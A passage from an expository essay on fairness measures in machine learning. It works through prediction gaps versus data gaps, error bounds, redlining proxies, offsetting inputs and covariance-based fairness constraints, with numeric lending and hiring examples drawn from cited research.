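| Normalised difference | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Group and approval are less correlated at the cautious lender than at the moderate one by both phi and the odds ratio, but the cautious lender discriminates more by both the ratio of approval rates and the normalised difference. Switching from the gap to one of these measures therefore makes the expectation true in some comparisons and false in others. The lemma holds for all three measures of discrimination in the table, so it is more robust than its proof.

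Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, seem at first to contradict the finding that the gap depends heavily on balance. They listed all 553,270,671 possible tables of counts for 56 people by group, recorded outcome and prediction, and treated each table as equally likely. They checked how the values of six fairness measures shifted as favourable outcomes or protected people became rarer. Changes in the base rate affected all six, but the prediction gap was one of the two most stable. Its values stayed symmetrical around zero, and the chance of a gap of exactly zero hardly changed. By contrast, a measure that compares approval rates only among people with favourable outcomes could take very few values when such people were rare.

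Žliobaitė varies the selection rate, which directly limits how large the gap can be, while Brzezinski and colleagues vary the base rate. Because they count all tables equally, many of their imaginary classifiers approve about half the people even when almost nobody has a favourable outcome. Real classifiers usually have a lower selection rate when the base rate is low.

Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from US census income data, and the prediction gap was again among the most stable measures. But they made women the same share of high earners as of low earners in every sample. This removed the data gap between the two groups, so the experiment can't show how the measure behaves when there is one.

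### When the groups' base rates differ

A low base rate for everyone changes how large a gap can be, but when one group has a lower base rate than the other, an accurate model will have a prediction gap. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) compares requiring a zero gap with requiring a model to be right equally often about both groups, among people with the same recorded outcome. A model can meet both requirements if the groups have equal base rates, but otherwise only by selecting at random. The paper therefore recommends checking for unequal base rates before interpreting a gap.

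*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) proposes removing the difference from the training data by tuning the data towards a phi of zero between the protected attribute and the recorded outcome. Zero is a safe target because phi, the odds ratio and the gap all indicate no difference at that point. Progress towards zero is harder to interpret because halving phi halves the gap only if the group sizes and the base rate stay the same.

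Even a phi of zero in the records may not mean equal treatment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until both groups had the same base rate. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies. Such studies typically involve sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

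## How a model's errors change the gap between groups

Under Lemma 2, a model's errors can make the gap between groups larger or smaller than it is in the training data, depending on whom the model wrongly approves and whom it wrongly refuses.

### False positives and false negatives

Start with one group's base rate, the share of its members with a favourable recorded outcome. A **false positive** is someone with an unfavourable outcome whom the model approves, which adds one person to the group's approvals. A **false negative** is someone with a favourable outcome whom the model refuses, which takes one away. So for any group

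selection rate = base rate + fp − fn

where fp and fn are the group's false positives and false negatives, each as a share of all its members. Subtracting the equation for the others (subscript 0) from the equation for the protected group (subscript 1) gives the **error identity**:

prediction gap = data gap + (fp₁ − fn₁) − (fp₀ − fn₀)

In the example of the ten job applicants, the rule that rejected everyone who applied for a job in education made one mistake, a false positive among the five men. So fp₀ is 0.20 and the other three error terms are 0. The prediction gap is therefore −0.40 − 0.20 = −0.60, which matches the gap found earlier.

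Wrong approvals and wrong refusals offset each other in a group's selection rate. If a model wrongly approves 30 people and wrongly refuses 30 others in the same group, the group's selection rate still equals its base rate.

### What Lemma 2 proves

The first part of Lemma 2, on perfect models, is the error identity with all four error terms at zero. In the second part, Liu and colleagues state that if a model is imperfect, its discrimination and that of its training data are "independent". They illustrate the idea with four people and a model that gives the favourable prediction only to high performers:

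| | Performance | Recorded outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | High | 1 | 1 |
| Second woman | Low | 0 | 0 |
| First man | Low | 1 | 0 |
| Second man | Low | 0 | 0 |

Half the women and half the men have the favourable outcome, so the data gap is 0. The model approves half the women and no men, so the prediction gap is 0.50 in the women's favour. Its only mistake is a false negative for one of the two men, so fn₀ is 0.50.

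The example shows that a model can have a gap when its training data have none. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model's inputs may be independent of the protected attribute. This is less convincing, because both groups would then have the same mix of inputs and the prediction gap would be zero. In the example, performance is a redline attribute, with a phi of 0.58 with both sex and the outcome. This also goes against their expectation that a redline attribute will predict poorly when both groups do equally well in the data.

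The proof of the second part also has a mistake. It gives a gap of 1, whatever the data, for a model that is right about everyone in the protected group and wrong about everyone else. The protected group's selection rate would equal its base rate, and the other group's would equal 1 minus its base rate. The gap is therefore the sum of the two base rates minus 1, which for the ten job applicants is 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.20.

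A model that approves everyone in the protected group and refuses everyone else has a prediction gap of 1 on any data, and Liu and colleagues probably meant this model. With that repair, their proof shows that the data gap alone does not determine the prediction gap. But among the ten applicants, this model would be wrong about three of the five women and four of the five men. "Independent" is too strong a word for the relationship between the two gaps when a model is usually right.

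### How far errors can move the gap

A group's false positives and false negatives together make up its error rate, e = fp + fn. The difference fp − fn can't be further from zero than their sum, so each group's selection rate is within e of its base rate. For the two groups together, this gives the **error bound**:

size of (prediction gap − data gap) ≤ e₁ + e₀

If a model is wrong about 5% of each group, its gap is within 0.10 of the data gap.

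Another example from Liu and colleagues illustrates the bound. One of six women and six of eight men have the favourable outcome, a data gap of −0.58. A model that makes a single mistake, refusing the one successful woman, has a gap of −0.75. A second model approves three of the six women and four of the eight men, so its gap is 0. Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that a small error rate can lead to large discrimination and a large error rate to none, but the first model added only 0.17 to a gap that was already large in the data. The second model must have been wrong about at least two women and two men. Those error rates, 2/6 and 2/8, add up to 0.58, which is exactly the change in the gap.

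The bound is the most that errors can change the gap, but the actual change is often much smaller because mistakes cancel out. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on US census data, classifiers with error rates of 19% had gaps close to the one in the records. A similar bound applies when several people label the same item and their labels are combined. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) bounds the difference between the gap in the combined labels and the gap in the true labels by the sum of two terms, one for each group. Both terms shrink exponentially as the number of annotators grows.

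For anyone checking a model, the trouble is that the bound uses each group's error rate, while developers often report only the overall one. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, point out that overall error can be small even if a minority group suffers a large error. If the protected group is 10% of the population, an overall error rate of 5% allows an error rate of 50% within it, because all the mistakes could fall there. The smaller the group, the less the overall figure guarantees:

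| Protected group's share of the population | Furthest the gap can move with an overall error of 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.00 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the protected group, and half of each group would repay. A model that refuses all 100 and is right about the other 900 is 95% accurate. The data gap is 0 and the prediction gap is −0.50.

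### Equal accuracy, different gaps

The gap can vary widely even when error rates are equal in both groups. The original example had 1,000 loan applicants, with 500 in each group and 500 in the redlined area. Suppose now that 250 people in each group would repay, so the data gap is 0. In the redlined area, 125 of the 300 protected applicants and 75 of the 200 others would repay. Elsewhere, 125 of the 200 protected applicants and 175 of the 300 others would repay.

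Three models each make 50 mistakes in each group:

| | Case one | Case two | Case three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: protected, redlined area | 100 of 300 | 125 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Approved: protected, elsewhere | 100 of 200 | 125 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Approved: others, redlined area | 100 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Approved: others, elsewhere | 200 of 300 | 175 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
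| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Phi of area and approval | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Gap | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In case one, all 50 mistakes in the protected group are false negatives and all 50 in the other group are false positives, so the protected group's selection rate drops from 50% to 40% and the other group's rises to 60%. In cases two and three, each group has 25 mistakes of each kind, so neither group's selection rate changes.

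Cases one and two have the same accuracy and the same correlations between area and approval, area and group (0.20), and group and outcome (0). But one model has a gap of 20 percentage points and the other has none, so these figures are not enough to determine the gap.

Case three is a counterexample to the expectation because its approvals correlate more strongly with the area than those in case one, yet it has no gap between the groups. The counterexamples built on base rates needed a large change in the selection rate or in the size of the redlined area. This one needs neither, since all three models approve 500 of the same 1,000 people.

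The product rule would give the first two models a gap of −0.20 × 0.20 = −0.04, but neither has that gap because the rule's condition does not hold here. In case one, for example, the model approves 33% of protected applicants in the redlined area but 50% of the other applicants there.

### Why mistakes may fall unevenly

Case one is extreme because every mistake hurts one group or helps the other, but there are reasons to expect a milder version in practice. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for this pattern in software that marks school science answers, where the protected group is pupils still learning English. They derive the same error identity and call a prediction gap wider than the data gap "bias amplification".

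In the study's data, only 3.76% of the English learners' answers received high marks, and these high-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers. Training minimises the average error over all answers, so mistakes on such a small set barely change that average. The model therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils' answers.

The wording of an answer then works as a redline attribute. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared answers with the same mark, using the internal representation of a language model called BERT. Given one answer from each group, a simple linear classifier could tell which was which about 80% of the time. A model that treats the phrasing typical of other pupils' good answers as a sign of knowledge will tend to undermark English learners who know the science. That adds false negatives in their group and may add false positives among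 the other pupils. Either effect can widen the gap, unless other mistakes offset it.

### When accuracy forces a gap

The error bound also gives the expectation some support. Suppose the data gap is −0.40 and the model is wrong about 5% of each group. The prediction gap must then lie between −0.50 and −0.30, whichever inputs the model uses and however strongly any of them correlates with group. This supports the remark by Liu and colleagues that any highly accurate model will discriminate heavily when the protected attribute and the outcome are highly correlated.

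If the gaps in two sets of records differ enough relative to the models' error rates, the records with the larger gap must produce the model with the larger gap. Suppose the data gaps are −0.40 and −0.15, and each set's model is wrong about 5% of the time in each group. The first model's gap is then at least 0.30 in size, and the second's is at most 0.25. With these error rates, the order is certain whenever the sizes of the data gaps differ by more than 0.20. If they are closer, errors could reverse the order.

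The correlation here is between group and outcome, and a redline attribute matters only through its effect on accuracy. If an address makes a model more accurate for both groups, the prediction gap cannot differ as much from the data gap. This rules out small prediction gaps when the data gap is large and large ones when the data gap is zero.

The biased loan officers illustrate the first situation. The gap in the data was −0.40, but the model that used only the area had a gap of −0.016, because its predictions differed from the officers' decisions for about 48% of applicants. In the more segregated city, the area tracked group more closely. This brought the model's predictions slightly closer to the officers' decisions, differing for about 45% of applicants, but moved its gap much closer to theirs, to −0.144.

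Some of those disagreements may be improvements. If the officers refused protected applicants who would have repaid, a model's approvals of those applicants count as errors by this measure, even though they are better lending decisions than the officers made.

### The cost of equal selection rates

The error bound also limits how accurate a model can be if it removes the gap. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a model selects both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more.

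The proof takes two steps. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate, as the error identity implies. If both groups have the same selection rate, the distances from it to the two base rates must together cover the space between them. With base rates of 40% for the protected group and 80% for the others, the choice of selection rate determines who bears the errors:

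| Selection rate for both groups | Minimum error, protected group | Minimum error, others | Minimum overall error, equal groups | Minimum overall error, protected group 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 4% |

The bottom right figure is another example of how little we can learn about a small group from overall accuracy. A model can be 96% accurate even if its predictions eliminate a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups in the data.

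Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census income data, where the base rates of men and women differ by 19.7 percentage points. They trained a neural network to predict income while a second network tried to guess each person's sex from the first one's internal representation. The first network incurred a penalty when the second succeeded. They varied the weight of this penalty:

| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Size of the prediction gap |
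|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Zhao and Gordon describe the results as consistent with their theory. They could hardly have contradicted it, because the bound follows from arithmetic. But the bound did little to constrain the network. Even without a penalty, the two error rates added up to 0.275, well above the 0.197 that equal selection rates require. The network could close most of the gap by changing which mistakes it made, without making many more. A penalty weight of 5 cut the gap by about five-sixths and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added far more error and hardly reduced the gap further.

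In a longer version with the same title, Zhao and Gordon (2022) compare their result to an uncertainty principle for fairness and extend it to more than two groups. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, note that the earlier work gives the exact minimum error only when the inputs fully determine the outcome. In that case, requiring equal selection rates does not reduce the best achievable accuracy if the groups have equal base rates. When the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, the requirement can reduce accuracy even if base rates are equal.

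For example, suppose half of the protected group and half of the other applicants would repay. The lender can tell exactly which of the other applicants would repay, but it can only sort the protected group into a quarter with an 80% chance of repaying and three quarters with a 40% chance. The most accurate policy approves anyone more likely than not to repay, so it approves 50% of the other applicants and 25% of the protected group. The prediction gap is −0.25, although the data gap is 0.

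The protected group has false negatives of 0.30 and false positives of 0.05, so by the error identity the gap is the difference, 0.25. The way to close it that adds the fewest errors is to approve a further quarter of the protected group, chosen from those with a 40% chance. This raises the group's error rate from 35% to 40%. Xian and colleagues solve the general problem similarly, by finding the changes to decisions that give every group the same selection rate while adding the least error.

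### When error rates are equal for each outcome

A different requirement brings back the product rule. Suppose a model approves the same share of people with favourable outcomes in both groups (the true positive rate, or TPR) and the same share of people with unfavourable outcomes (the false positive rate, or FPR). Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the gap for such a model:

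prediction gap = data gap × (TPR − FPR)

This is the product rule with the recorded outcome in place of the redlined area, because predictions now depend on group only through the outcome. With rates of 95% and 5%, a data gap of −0.40 becomes a prediction gap of −0.36. If the two rates stay the same, a larger data gap always means a larger prediction gap for models that meet this condition and do better than chance.

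The formula shows that when base rates differ, such a model can have no gap only if the two rates are equal, which means it selects at random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives a mortgage example in which they are equal. Of 2,000 younger applicants, 10% repaid on time, compared with a third of 6,000 more experienced workers. In both groups, the bank selects 30% of those who repaid and 30% of those who did not, so its overall selection rate is also 30% for each group.

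Smola and Smola also calculate what partial progress costs. If fraction p of all people have the favourable outcome, a model with the same TPR and FPR in both groups has an overall error of at least

(the smaller of p and 1 − p) × (1 − size of prediction gap/size of data gap)

For two groups of equal size with base rates of 40% and 80%, p is 0.6. Halving the gap requires an error rate of at least 20%, and closing it requires at least 40%, the same error rate as approving everyone. A model that only has to select both groups at the same rate could close the gap with an error rate of 20%, because it could make different kinds of mistakes in each group.

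## How other inputs offset or reverse a redline attribute's effect

A lender's model rarely relies on address alone. It may also use income, savings or years in the same job, and an input that favours the protected group can cancel the effect of the address. Approvals can then be correlated with area, and area with group membership, even though approvals are barely correlated with group membership.

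### Correlation along a chain

Film ratings are a simple example of this pattern in real data. *Paradoxes in Film Ratings* (Moore, 2006) examines 100 films picked at random from a guide by the critic Leonard Maltin. Newer films tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.51, and longer films tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.32. But the correlation between year and rating was −0.15, weak enough to be due to chance. When Moore separated the films under 90 minutes from the rest, newer films had lower ratings in both groups, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.28. In the full sample, the greater length of newer films had hidden most of this negative correlation.

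Redlining has the same structure, with group, area and approval in place of year, length and rating. Write r₁ for the correlation of A with P, and r₂ for the correlation of A with D̂. The correlation of P with D̂ must then lie within

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves this by splitting both P and D̂ into a part proportional to A and a remainder that is uncorrelated with A. With every variable rescaled to have the same spread,

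correlation of P and D̂ = r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] × (correlation of the two remainders)

The last correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, which gives the range. If it is zero, as it was for classifier X, only r₁r₂ is left, so the product rule holds. In a model with more inputs, the remainder of D̂ includes their contributions.

The post also shows that r₁r₂ is the average result for variables picked at random, in a precise geometrical sense. The product is therefore a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the two correlations, but knowing what causes them allows a better guess.

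The sign of the third correlation is certain only if the product is larger in absolute value than the square root. Squaring both and simplifying gives r₁² + r₂² > 1, a result that Moore credits to Langford, Schwertman and Owens (2001). If the two correlations are equally strong, each must exceed about 0.71. In the film data, the squares add up to only 0.36.

Three pairs of correlations show how much the range can vary:

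| A with P (r₁) | A with D̂ (r₂) | Product | Possible correlation of P with D̂ | The same, for yes/no variables split half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.90 to 0.66 | −0.60 to 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

In the first row, almost anything is possible. In the second, both correlations are so strong that the third has to be strong too.

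The last column follows from a result in *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (Huber and Marić, 2017), which uses the share of people for whom two yes/no variables have the same value. If both variables split the population in half, a correlation of 0.9 means they agree for 95% of people, and a correlation of 0 means they agree for 50%. In the third row, A and P differ for only 5% of people. D̂ agrees with A for 50% of people, so it agrees with P for between 45% and 55%, and the correlation between D̂ and P is between −0.10 and 0.10.

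The 0.44 in the third row is the limit given by the theorem of Zhao and colleagues when predictions do not correlate with such an attribute. Yes/no variables can come close to this limit if the splits are very unequal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants belong to the protected group, 81 of them live in the redlined area, and nobody else lives there. A lender refuses the 19 protected applicants who live elsewhere, whom it identifies from another input, and approves everyone else. Area then has a correlation of 0.90 with group and almost zero with approval, but the correlation between group and approval is −0.43, and the gap in approval rates is −0.19.

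### A gap in the opposite direction

The other inputs can also favour the protected group. Of the same 1,000 loan applicants, **Classifier Z** approves 20% of those in the redlined area and 80% of those elsewhere. It also uses income. Suppose protected applicants earn more than their neighbours in both areas, perhaps because landlords in still better districts turned them away.

| | Protected group (P=1) | Others (P=0) | Total |
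|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in the redlined area | 80 of 300 (27%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Approved elsewhere | 180 of 200 (90%) | 220 of 300 (73%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Approved overall | 260 of 500 (52%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Classifier Z's decisions follow the area much more closely than classifier X's, with a phi of area and approval of −0.60 compared with −0.40. But Z's gap is half the size and favours the protected group, at +0.04 compared with −0.08. Both classifiers approve 500 of the same 1,000 people, so a change in the selection rate or in where people live can't explain the difference.

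The gap in approval rates between protected applicants and others has two parts. In each group, the approval rate is 63.3 percentage points lower in the redlined area than elsewhere. The share of applicants living in that area is 20 points higher in the protected group, so area contributes −0.633 × 0.20 = −0.127 to the gap. Within each area, protected applicants have an approval rate 16.7 points higher than other applicants there, which contributes +0.167. The sum is +0.04, so the protected group's overall approval rate is 4 points higher.

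The product rule would give −0.60 × 0.20 = −0.12 for the part due to area. It uses the approval rates in the "Total" column, which already mix the effects of area and income. There is only one way to split the two parts here because the difference between areas is the same for both groups. Otherwise, the split would depend on which group's rates one took as the baseline.

Classifier Z also shows what happens when the link between area and group becomes stronger and nothing else changes. Keep the four approval rates in the table, and keep half of all applicants in the redlined area, but vary how segregated the city is:

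| Share living in the redlined area: protected group, others | Phi of area and group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | +0.167 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.20 | +0.040 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.40 | −0.087 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.60 | −0.213 |

Each step shifts the gap against the protected group by the same amount, 0.127, so more segregation always makes that group worse off relative to the others, as expected. But the gap initially favours the protected group, so it shrinks to zero at a phi of about 0.26 before growing in the other direction. If any difference between the groups counts as discrimination, whichever group it favours, there is less discrimination at a phi of 0.20 than at 0.

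A similar cancellation can occur among the features that a neural network extracts from an image. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) studies medical image classifiers whose final score is a sum of contributions, one from each feature, and compares groups among people with the same true outcome. If some features raise one group's average score and others lower it, the groups' average scores can be nearly equal even though the contributions differ a lot. The paper therefore measures how much of the total difference in contributions cancels out. For classifier Z, the increases and decreases add up to 0.293 when their signs are ignored, and all but 0.04 of that cancels.

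### Estimating the gap without group data

An auditor often has the figures for each area but not each applicant's group. US lenders aren't allowed to collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards, so regulators estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that this information generally isn't enough to determine the gap between groups.

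Their method finds the most extreme gaps that fit the known totals. Suppose an auditor knows how many applicants from each group live in each area and how many approvals classifier Z made there. Of the 100 approvals in the redlined area, anywhere from none to all could have gone to protected applicants. Elsewhere there were 400 approvals but only 300 unprotected applicants, so between 100 and 200 approvals went to protected applicants. The protected group therefore received between 100 and 300 approvals overall, and the gap is between −0.60 and +0.20. This matches the range in the first row of the earlier table, since all three variables split these applicants in half.

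More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. The range shrinks to a single value only if, in every area, all the residents belong to one group or all of them get the same decision. Otherwise the auditor has to assume something about how lenders treat the two groups within each area. The usual assumption is that lenders treat both groups alike, which would give a gap of −0.12 for classifier Z, but the true gap is +0.04.

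Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011–12, using the applicants' county, income or both in place of the area. Mortgage records include race, so the researchers could calculate the true gaps. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow. A strong correlation between an attribute and group membership therefore helps an auditor measure the gap, but the gap may be large or small.

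### Hair length and work experience

A redline attribute can itself be the input that closes the gap in outcomes between groups. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) simulates 2,000 applicants to an employer that had always hired on work experience alone. The women averaged five years of experience and the men eleven, so the employer had hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

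An ordinary model based its hiring predictions on experience and gave no weight to hair length. It matched the employer's past decisions for 96% of the test applicants, and the women's hiring rate was 26% of the men's. A second model's training penalised correlation between sex and the predictions. Training used sex, but the finished model took only experience and hair length as inputs. It favoured applicants with long hair. The women's hiring rate rose to 105% of the men's, while agreement with the employer's past decisions fell to 74%.

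The arithmetic is the same as for classifier Z, except that experience lowers women's average score relative to men's and hair length raises it. In the simulation, women's hair is 17.5 cm long on average and men's is 7.8 cm. A score that adds the two inputs gives both sexes the same average if each centimetre of hair counts as much as about 0.6 years of experience.

Giving more weight to a redline attribute almost eliminated the difference between the groups. This required a deliberate constraint, because training for accuracy alone gives no reason to reward long hair. The example shows that a redline attribute can reduce a gap, but it is not evidence that ordinary training tends to use one this way.

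Lipton and colleagues present the example as a warning. The model rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because they had short hair, though they would have been hired under the old practice. It hired several men with too little experience because they had long hair. The model helps people who resemble the typical woman, whatever their sex, and harms those who resemble the typical man. Comparing only men's and women's hiring rates cannot reveal this.

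Lipton and colleagues would rather use sex openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. The employer could then hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men, and could set the cut-offs so that no woman lost a job she would otherwise have got. They prove that separate cut-offs also give the best accuracy for any chosen limit on the gap in selection rates. Their argument is convincing on accuracy and the treatment of individuals, but it does not settle whether an employer can use separate cut-offs. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) points out that the law may forbid direct use of the protected attribute, or the attribute may be unavailable when the model makes its predictions. It also notes that later work has proved, for classification, Lipton and colleagues' conjecture that models that have to equalise selection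 rates without seeing the protected attribute implicitly rely on an estimate of it.

If the other inputs fully reveal group, a model without access to the protected attribute can do everything that a model with access can. If they reveal little, it is less able to close the gap in selection rates between groups. A stronger correlation between the redline attributes and group can therefore make equal selection rates easier to achieve, contrary to the usual expectation. Lipton and colleagues warn that this also gives developers a reason to add inputs that predict group but not performance.

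The researchers also tested the method on real data from about 9,000 people who applied for a master's degree at a large US university. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions in the data to rejections. The other inputs, such as country and area of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. With the constraint, this ratio never rose above 77.6%. Of the 43 test applicants who lost their places because of the constraint, five were women whose other details resembled those of male applicants. Separate cut-offs for men and women could make the two rates almost equal while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

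The constraint brought the groups' selection rates closer together in three of five public datasets. The largest improvement was in a dataset on customers leaving a company, where the ratio between married and unmarried customers' selection rates rose from 49% to 84%. In the other two datasets the ratio worsened slightly, from 31% to 29% for predictions that women have high incomes and from 88% to 85% for predictions of credit card default. The training method only approximates the constraint, so it does not guarantee an improvement even when the inputs would allow one.

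### When other inputs widen the gap

Offsetting requires an input that favours the group that the redline attribute disadvantages. It is unlikely when the remaining inputs disadvantage the same group. Suppose protected applicants earn less than their neighbours, and a lender makes these decisions:

| | Protected group (P=1) | Others (P=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in the redlined area | 40 of 300 (13%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
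| Approved elsewhere | 140 of 200 (70%) | 260 of 300 (87%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Approved overall | 180 of 500 (36%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The totals for each area are the same as for classifier Z, so the correlations of area with group and with approval are also the same. But the gap is −0.28 instead of +0.04. The area contributes −0.113, and the differences within areas contribute −0.167.

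Some inputs favour one group in part of their range and the other group elsewhere. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) examines such cases with simulated data. Two such inputs reinforce each other if they favour the same group in the same parts of the range, and offset each other if they do not.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented lending example of partial offsetting. In a rich neighbourhood, a lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group. In a poor neighbourhood, it approves 20% and 30%. But 70% of the disadvantaged group live in the poor neighbourhood, compared with 30% of the advantaged group, so the disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is 45%, against 55% for the advantaged group. The difference in where the groups live puts the disadvantaged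 group 20 percentage points behind, and the lender's preference for that group offsets 10 of those points.

They then looked at about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011–12 and found no such offsetting. They estimated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants from the population of each census tract, a small geographic area. The estimate divides each tract's approvals among the groups by their share of residents, which assumes that lenders treat neighbours alike. The estimated gaps were narrower than the true ones, calculated from applicants' reported race. Lenders must therefore have approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often, on average, than white applicants from the same tracts. Black and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was a large majority than elsewhere.

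In these records, the differences between areas and the differences within them disadvantaged the same groups. The reason is unclear, because neighbours may differ in income, debt or credit history and the analysis did not adjust for these. But a lender that adds such inputs to a model based on addresses can't assume that they will cancel the effect of the address, and in this market they would probably have made it worse.

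An input can widen the gap even if it is uncorrelated with group. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives an example with scores in two courses. The first score is the sum of ability and a number that depends only on the person's group. The second depends only on ability. If ability varies a lot, the first score is only weakly correlated with group, and the second is uncorrelated with it. A classifier that subtracts the second score from the first removes ability and is left with the group number, so it can separate the groups perfectly.

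## What a single correlation figure misses about cut-offs and small clusters

Most of the examples so far used yes/no variables, which are unrelated if their correlation is zero. A numeric variable, such as the length of a credit history, can have no correlation with group membership and still reveal who belongs to the group. For this reason, some researchers accept that a model's dependence on a redline attribute matters but argue that an average figure such as a correlation measures it badly.

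### Limiting covariance instead of the gap

Many classifiers give each applicant a score and approve everyone whose score is above a cut-off. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted to train such classifiers to pass the 80% test for approval rates. But training improves a model by small adjustments, and a small adjustment often moves nobody across the cut-off. The approval rates then stay the same, so the training procedure can't use them to choose the next adjustment.

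Zafar and colleagues limit the **covariance** between the protected attribute and the score instead. Covariance is correlation before anyone rescales the variables to have the same spread:

covariance = average of (P − p) × score

Here p is the protected group's share of all applicants. The developer picks a limit c and searches for the most accurate model with a covariance between −c and c. The protected attribute is needed only for training. In a longer version of the paper, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) call this covariance a "tractable proxy" for several common definitions of unfairness.

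With two groups, the formula simplifies to

covariance = p(1 − p) × (protected group's average score − others' average score)

Limiting the covariance therefore limits the difference between the two groups' average scores. Suppose nine of ten protected applicants score −1 and the tenth scores +9, while nine of ten other applicants score +1 and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, so the covariance is 0. But with a cut-off of 0, the lender approves 10% of the protected group and 90% of the others, a gap of −0.80.

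Equal approval rates also don't guarantee a covariance near zero, even in a large training set, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do. Suppose two groups are the same size and a lender approves everyone who scores above 0. Half of each group scores −1, the rest of the protected group scores +1, and the rest of the other group scores +9. The lender approves 50% of each group, but the average score is 0 in the protected group and 4 in the other, so the covariance is −1.

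### One cut-off or all of them

The difference between two groups' average scores equals the gap added up over every possible cut-off. For the twenty applicants in the first example, the gap depends on the cut-off like this:

| Cut-off | Protected applicants approved | Others approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −9 and −1 | 100% | 90% | +0.10 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 10% | 90% | −0.80 |
| Between 1 and 9 | 10% | 0% | +0.10 |

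The three ranges are 8, 2 and 8 points wide, so the total is 0.8 − 1.6 + 0.8 = 0. The small gaps in the protected group's favour cover more cut-offs, so they cancel the large gap against it. A lender uses only one cut-off, and in this example it falls in the range with the large gap.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove a related result in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. Adding the same number to everyone's score has the same effect as moving the cut-off. It can change the gap a great deal, but it never changes the covariance. A limit on the covariance therefore does not restrict where the cut-off goes.

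One solution is to set fairness requirements at the cut-offs that matter. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) does this for models that predict a number. For example, a developer can require equal approval rates at a chosen cut-off, or equal access to the top tenth of scores. Each added requirement makes the two groups' score distributions more alike, so the developer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

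### People far from the cut-off

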